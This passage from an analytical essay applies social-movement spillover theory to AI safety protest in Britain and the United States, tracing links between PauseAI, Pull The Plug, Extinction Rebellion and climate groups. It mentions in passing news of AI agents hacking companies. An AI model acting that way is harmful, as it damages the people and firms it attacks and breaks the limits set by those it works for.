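Climate activists had used both tactics not long before. People in Australia, India, Germany and Britain had gone on hunger strike over the climate, but they were pressing governments, and the AI hunger strikers targeted companies. Trazzi's stated inspiration, however, was Gandhi, and the climate movement had borrowed its methods too. On its *About* page, Extinction Rebellion UK traces its civil disobedience to the Indian independence movement, the suffragettes and the American civil rights movement. Someone who blocks a door in San Francisco could have got the idea from any of these movements, so, as with the peace movement's affinity groups, we can't credit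 one source without further evidence. Climate protest may have changed the external environment by making police, courts and reporters more used to such actions, but this is a guess.

### Citizens' assemblies

The demand for citizens' assemblies is much easier to trace to the climate movement. In a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people hears from experts and then decides on policy, somewhat like a jury. Extinction Rebellion's third demand is that the government create an assembly on climate and ecological justice and "be led by" it. Pull The Plug wants the British government to fund assemblies on AI whose decisions would be binding. The group says it will set up an assembly itself if ministers prefer to listen to industry lobbyists.

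The demand for citizens' assemblies is the clearest thing that AI protest took from the climate movement. Extinction Rebellion made this demand years before Pull The Plug existed, and Lurken co-founded both groups. PauseAI, which no climate activist is known to have founded, asks for a treaty instead. Transformer points out that assemblies have been a common demand in campaigns on climate and economics, so Atkinson or Lurken could have got the idea elsewhere, but Extinction Rebellion is by far the most likely source.

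PauseAI took up citizens' assemblies at its events but apparently not in its programme. On 28 February 2026 the two groups marched together past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports that the coalition asked for both binding citizens' assemblies and a global pause on frontier research. The day ended with what PauseAI (2026) described as a citizens' assembly-style gathering. But *One year of PauseAI UK*, published a few months later, sets out a plan for a global pause under an international agency and leaves assemblies out of it. Hadden found a similar pattern in climate activism, where newcomers enlarged the protests without changing the groups already there.

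### Extinction Rebellion takes up AI

The claim that climate organisations later took up AI has the best support. An Extinction Rebellion media volunteer joined the February march and wrote about it in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026). She applied the group's three demands to AI: tell the truth about the risks, act now on safeguards, and decide together through bodies such as citizens' assemblies. She also extended the group's usual account of who is to blame, arguing that the same concentration of power in technology, fossil fuels, finance, the military and the media lies behind many crises. Her crowd estimate of "thousands" is much too high. Transformer reported about 300 people at the peak, and Pull The Plug itself claimed 500 over the whole day.

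By the end of 2026, Extinction Rebellion was helping to organise AI protest. On 5 December, it and Pull The Plug led hundreds of people from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). The marchers demanded state controls on AI and on the growth of data centres. The Telugu-language report *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం* (Kumar, 2026) also names both groups and describes worries about jobs and about decisions made by big companies. PauseAI had held a separate rally on 21 November that drew around 1,000 people, which it called its largest to date. These accounts come from small online outlets, and Mills does not say who counted either crowd.

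The climate movement can fairly be said to have seeded Pull The Plug, through Lurken, but the dates rule out saying the same of PauseAI or of AI safety protest in Britain as a whole. Joseph Miller told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that he and Alistair Stewart were the only protesters at PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. Pull The Plug started more than two years later, and Extinction Rebellion's volunteer joined a march that AI campaigners had already organised. Some influence may even have gone the other way. She wrote that the marchers were "asking for a pause", which is PauseAI's word, although she wanted the pause so that the public could decide what to build.

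PauseAI's later growth does not seem to depend on climate groups either. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that PauseAI and Pull The Plug turned out in equal numbers in February, so PauseAI brought perhaps 150 people. If the November figure is right, PauseAI drew more than six times as many then, without Pull The Plug. Between February and November, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days of that warning and of news about AI agents hacking companies.

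### One movement or two?

It is hard to say whether a climate group's campaign against data centres belongs to the same movement as a campaign to prevent human extinction from AI. Their grievances are different. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft, pressure on public services, environmental damage and harm to marginalised groups, but does not mention extinction. Marchers could sign up for a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. PauseAI UK says it focuses on human-level and superhuman AI, not current harms. It does talk about lost jobs and autonomous weapons, partly because it thinks concern about them can lead people to worry about extinction.

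The same difference shows up among volunteers. When a passer-by asked the Extinction Rebellion volunteer about her biggest fears, she thought first of warfare and surveillance, but started with data centres' energy and water use because that was easier to explain. Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, put her astrophysics degree on hold because she thinks AI could wipe out humanity within two years.

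Still, the two groups can with good reason be seen as one movement. A movement needs only a more or less coherent struggle, and both groups want to slow the same companies down. Lurken told Transformer that campaigners need not choose between present harms and future catastrophes. Opposition to data centres has also brought people together. Many of the February marchers mentioned data centres, and Global Action Plan, which coordinated demonstrations against them around Britain that weekend, supported the march.

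Campaigners focused on AI extinction risk also have a practical reason to want allies. In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about different harms from AI and then rated their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that human extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. A march about jobs and water may reach people who would not respond to one about extinction.

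The two sides want different remedies. A data centre that ran on renewable power and used little water would meet much of the environmental objection but would not reduce the risk of extinction. A treaty that halted the training of more powerful models would leave existing data centres running and would not address surveillance or copyright. A binding citizens' assembly could also vote to keep building, whereas PauseAI wants a particular outcome. Nguyen cited data centres' water use as an example of an issue on which AI safety people and other critics of AI struggle to agree.

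The two are better described as separate movements that sometimes work in coalition. They have the same opponents and both want AI to slow down, but either could achieve its goals without resolving most of the other's complaints. Protesters may not distinguish between them so sharply. Some placards at the December march read "Stop AI before it stops us", which would also have suited PauseAI's rally.

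## What spillover theory predicts, and how the predictions fare

Meyer and Whittier developed the idea of spillover to explain a change that had already happened. The three predictions below about AI safety advocacy are inferences from their work and later research, each with the evidence that would count against it.

1. **Inherited habits.** Groups whose founders came from an earlier movement will organise and quarrel differently from other groups in the field. This is wrong if groups with different origins behave alike, or if people with the same background end up on opposite sides.
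2. **Shared goals.** AI and climate groups that protest together and use similar tactics will go on to adopt each other's goals. This is wrong if the joint protests leave both programmes unchanged, or if movements with no such history take up AI just as often.
3. **Spillout.** Causes that lose activists and donors to AI will weaken. This is wrong if those causes keep their strength, or if the people and money come back.

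The prediction about inherited habits mostly explains events after the fact, because the founders' careers and their groups' behaviour were already known. The other two predictions also apply to future events.

### Inherited habits

In its general form, this prediction fits the cases poorly. Elmore and Miller came from effective altruism and Meindertsma from business, yet all three took up protest. De Simone and Nguyen both came from climate work but disagree about alliances. PauseAI and Stop AI split over illegal action, and no known difference in the founders' earlier activism explains the split.

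PauseAI's structure also owes little to its founder's past. National groups run their own work, but they pass important press requests to the central organisation and use the PauseAI name under a licence it can withdraw. PauseAI says this is to stop the message changing as the movement spreads. It sees itself as a "change agent", a term from Bill Moyer, an American activist who thought a lasting movement needed citizens, reformers, rebels and change agents who organise everyone else. This is emulation, because Moyer's ideas are available to anyone who reads him.

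Spillover theory's narrower predictions fare better than its broad ones. Johnston brought corporate campaigning from animal welfare, and Pull The Plug's demand for citizens' assemblies very probably came from Extinction Rebellion. People seem to carry particular tactics and demands from one movement to another more reliably than a general style of politics.

Treating Elmore's turn to protest as a reaction against effective altruism would save the general claim only by making it untestable, because no founder could be a counterexample if both imitation and rejection count as inheritance. A fairer test would name the trait in advance. For instance, if the trait is pressing single companies with precise requests, the next AI groups that former animal campaigners start should do this more often than groups with other founders.

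### What makes movements share goals

Ring-Ramirez and Earl studied when one movement takes up another's goals. They examined every possible pair of movements instead of preselecting cases. They used New York Times reports of protests in New York state from 1960 to 1995 and sorted the protesters' demands into 27 movements, including the peace, environmental and animal rights movements. Each of their 10,511 observations is one pair of movements in a year when at least one of the two protested.

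They recorded agenda spillover if any one of four methods detected it:

- a statistically significant rise, from one year to the next, in protests that raised both causes
- a pair that often protested together and seldom apart
- a cluster of three or more causes that stayed linked for at least two years
- two causes with unusually similar connections to the other causes.

These thresholds are meant to exclude issue bricolage, where two causes merely appear at the same protest. When one method found a case, at least one other also found it 37 to 58 percent of the time, which means many cases rest on a single method.

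A logistic regression then estimated which conditions made agenda spillover more likely. The best-fitting version gave these results:

| Condition | Association with agenda spillover |
|---|---|
| Joint protest in the previous three years | Positive, significant |
| Agenda spillover in the previous three years | Not significant |
| Similar tactics in the previous year | Positive, significant |
| Difference in status in the previous year | Positive for moderate differences, then negative; significant |
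| Later years of the period | Negative, significant |
| More protests by either movement | Positive, significant; levels off for the less active movement |
| Congressional hearings | Positive for the movement with fewer hearings, negative for the one with more; both significant |
| A Democratic president or more Democratic senators | Not significant |

The table omits effect sizes because the published figures cannot be right as labelled. Ring-Ramirez and Earl describe them as changes in probability, but the figure for recent joint protest, a yes-or-no condition, is above 1, and a probability cannot change by more than 1.

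"Status" here measures how connected a movement was, not its prestige. In 1968, 16 movements were active and 74 protests raised at least two causes. African American civil rights featured in 19 of those protests, so its status was 19 ÷ (15 × 74), or about 0.017. Agenda spillover was most likely between movements whose status differed moderately.

Earlier agenda spillover added nothing detectable to the effect of having protested together. This is less surprising given that the model already accounts for joint protest, and most pairs with a history of spillover had presumably protested together too.

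### A worked example of tactical overlap

Ring-Ramirez and Earl measure the similarity of two movements' tactics with a simple fraction:

*tactical overlap = tactics that both movements used ÷ tactics that either movement used*

Suppose, for illustration, that in one year AI groups used marches, lobbying, open letters, blockades and hunger strikes, while climate groups used marches, lobbying, blockades, hunger strikes, school strikes and shareholder campaigns. The groups used seven different tactics in total and shared four of them, so the overlap is 4 ÷ 7, or about 0.57. The average overlap in the New York data was 0.14, and slightly more than half of the pairs shared no tactics, partly because one movement in a pair could be inactive.

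The overlap depends heavily on which groups count as AI groups. If the AI list leaves out blockades and hunger strikes, which PauseAI does not use, the two lists share only marches and lobbying, and the overlap falls to 2 ÷ 7, or about 0.29. The formula also ignores frequency, so one hunger strike counts as much as a hundred marches.

### Are AI and climate groups adopting each other's goals?

Given these findings, AI and climate groups are good candidates for agenda spillover. They share several tactics and marched together in London twice in 2026, most recently in the December protest that Mills describes.

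Climate groups in the United States also lent their names to a protest that used the extinction argument. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* announced the protest for 20 October 2026 and quoted someone who puts the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 percent. The partners included Sunrise Movement (a youth climate organisation), Climate Defenders, Food & Water Watch and Stop the AI Race. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported that protesters in San Francisco wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress.

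One walkout is only issue bricolage. The connection would have to last through 2027 to meet the two-year standard that Ring-Ramirez and Earl apply to clusters of causes. Their measure treats a pair of movements as a unit, so it does not show which one changed. So far the influence seems to run mostly one way, with climate groups taking up AI while PauseAI keeps its own programme.

The walkout's partners also included Women's March and National Nurses United, a trade union. If groups like these had no earlier contact with AI campaigners, joint protest and similar tactics would explain little, and a better explanation might be that AI had become an issue for American progressives generally. Checking this would require a record of which groups had protested together before October.

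It is also uncertain how far findings from 1960–1995 apply today. Ring-Ramirez and Earl suggest that digital tools, by making organising easier, may have reduced the importance of past collaboration and political opportunity, while status and similar tactics may matter as much as before. They also ask whether the pattern holds in other countries, a question relevant to the London marches.

The study found that agenda spillover became less common across all 27 movements between 1960 and 1995. This finding is especially easy to misapply to AI safety advocacy, which is young, because the study did not measure how old each movement was. Ring-Ramirez and Earl think spillover may have declined because activists borrow broad ideas such as civil rights early in a wave of protest, and they suspect the trend partly reflects the loss of Democratic power over the same decades. Neither explanation implies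 that a movement founded in 2023 should be unusually open to other causes.

### Spillout

Contact between movements can also weaken one of them. In *Spillover or Spillout?* (2008), Hadden and Tarrow asked why the American global justice movement faded after its success at the 1999 Seattle protests, while its European counterpart flourished. A general decline in activism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 cannot explain this, because a strong antiwar movement grew in the same period.

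Hadden and Tarrow compared the two continents and collected data on organising in Seattle. They blamed a more repressive atmosphere for transnational protest, a politically inspired link between such protest and terrorism, and spillout. In spillout, activists moved into the related but differently structured antiwar movement and hollowed out the one they left. These causes are hard to separate because repression gave activists a reason to leave anyway, so the antiwar movement may have taken in people who were already leaving.

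Navrátil (2010), in *Between the Spillover and the Spillout*, found a different outcome in the Czech Republic. Global justice protest there peaked in September 2000, when 10,000 to 12,000 people demonstrated against the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in Prague, and then fell sharply. The global justice groups became the core of Czech antiwar protest. Of 37 antiwar events between January 2003 and July 2006, they organised 19 alone and helped organise another 8.

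This looks like spillout if judged by public protest, but Navrátil counts it as such only if a movement's message, alliances and identity have all moved to the new cause. In a survey of 18 global justice groups, 16 had been active against war from the start, but only 3 described themselves as part of the antiwar movement, and all 3 ranked that identity below another. Navrátil concludes that the groups had worked for a new cause without giving up the old one.

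The way Navrátil chose the groups favours that conclusion, because a group had to call itself "alter-globalist", the local term for the global justice movement, to be included. A group that had completely abandoned that identity would not have qualified, so the survey was likely to miss the clearest cases of spillout. Even so, strikingly few of the groups that did qualify had adopted an antiwar identity.

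Testing the theory on AI requires finding out what happened to the causes that activists and donors left. Elmore and Johnston moved from animal welfare to AI, but two cases are not enough to tell whether others replaced them or whether animal groups became weaker. A proper test would compare staff and grants in animal welfare, climate and other effective altruist causes before and after 2023, trace where the departing people and money went, and count those who returned.

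PauseAI's budget is too small to have taken a large share of any major cause's funding. Any large diversion of money more plausibly went to the rest of AI safety, which is far better funded. PauseAI lists drawing money away from better uses as one of its risks. It considers the effect hard to observe directly and proposes to check whether its donations come from the same pool as funding for other valuable work.

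Extinction Rebellion and Sunrise joined AI protests under their own names. This resembles the Czech case more than the American one, although groups can keep their names while their members spend their time elsewhere.

### Does AI safety suit a mass movement?

AI safety advocacy could itself lose its original purpose. Leicht argued this two weeks before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book for general readers. Leicht thinks most public support for regulating AI does not come from fear of losing control of it, so a mass movement would have to recruit people who care about jobs, inequality, the environment or the power of technology companies, and their concerns could take over.

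Leicht thinks AI safety is especially vulnerable because its demands have to keep changing. Useful policy depends on how companies build AI and how competitive Chinese models are. A movement founded to stop AI development at the level of GPT-4, or to fix a limit on training compute, would now be asking for something unworkable. Experts can drop an outdated proposal, but members who joined to fight for it may see the change as betrayal. The movement then splits or keeps making the old demand.

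Visible results could help members accept a change of focus. Road safety campaigners can track the number of deaths, so they can move from seatbelts to speed limits without appearing to give up. AI safety advocates cannot observe whether the risk of extinction is falling. Some apparent victories might even be harmful, for instance if a company stopped releasing its most advanced models but kept using them internally.

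Leicht also worries that organising would discredit the support that already exists. In 2025, 99 American senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht thinks they did so partly because they believed the opposition was grassroots. If AI safety donors had already been building a movement, the moratorium's supporters could have called the opposition manufactured. Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

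PauseAI agrees that a movement cannot rally behind a long list of carefully qualified policies, so it asks for a pause and leaves the technical details to policy organisations. Its main argument for a movement is that politicians who accept the danger still have little reason to act. At PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with its position but asked for more public support. She is only one politician, and PauseAI reports her response in an appeal for funds, but it is what one would expect if politicians face too little public pressure.

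PauseAI also describes the pause as a means to an end and says it would back a better policy if one appeared. Leicht argues that its members might refuse to follow. Who is right depends on whether people join to prevent a catastrophe in whatever way works or because they want AI to stop.

There is little sign so far that the movement is stuck on its first demand. PauseAI began after an open letter called for a six-month halt, and it now wants a binding treaty. Its known split was over tactics. Leicht also wrote that AI safety had no goal as ambitious as Brexit, which united people with very different grievances. That fairly described campaigns for transparency rules and whistleblower protection, but a treaty to halt advanced AI is at least as ambitious. A harder test would come if experts decided that a pause had become useless or harmful.

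The worry about capture has more evidence behind it, because the PauseAI Australia director's estimate of recruits' motives fits Leicht's account of where support comes from. One participant in the February march in London, who favours such coalitions, complained that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned extinction. PauseAI relies on shared messaging rules and control of its name to prevent drift. It can use these to discipline a national group, but not to control why people turn up.

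### Events as a rival explanation

The growth of AI protest in late 2026 may owe more to events than to anything activists inherited from earlier movements. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, after three years of research at Anthropic and OpenAI. The resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days and led three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to back the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

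Events clearly explain the timing of the surge better than existing networks do. PauseAI's sign-ups surged within days of the resignation, the American walkout came about six weeks after the resignation, and PauseAI's largest rally came a month after the walkout. Effective altruism, animal welfare and climate networks had existed for years, so their existence alone cannot explain a surge that began in September.

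But similar events had drawn a weaker response. The News International points out that Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever had all raised alarms before Coxon. By September 2026 there were more groups for worried people to join, and news of AI agents hacking companies had made the danger easier to believe. Either change could explain why the response to Coxon was stronger.

*Where is the AI safety movement?*, a Waging Nonviolence article by a writer from Social Change Lab, had argued that trigger events mostly amplify existing movements, as Chernobyl did for the campaign against nuclear power. It suggested that AI's trigger might be a weapons failure, a medical disaster, mass unemployment or a data breach. It did not mention a resignation letter, but PauseAI's national groups were already in place when the letter appeared.

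Comparing places with and without an active group in August 2026 would be one way to separate the explanations. If events mainly drove recruitment, sign-ups should have risen about equally in both. If existing groups mattered, the places that had them should have gained more members and, especially, kept more of them. Turnout would be a better measure than sign-ups, which take almost no effort. PauseAI's recruitment strategy draws on research into Freedom Summer, the 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. That research found that, among applicants, friendships with other participants and earlier organising experience were better predictors of who went than strength of conviction.

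The event was not entirely independent of the older networks either. A senior safety researcher at Anthropic agreed with Coxon's warning, which made it harder to dismiss. The inside strategy that Elmore criticised may therefore have helped bring people to the protests.
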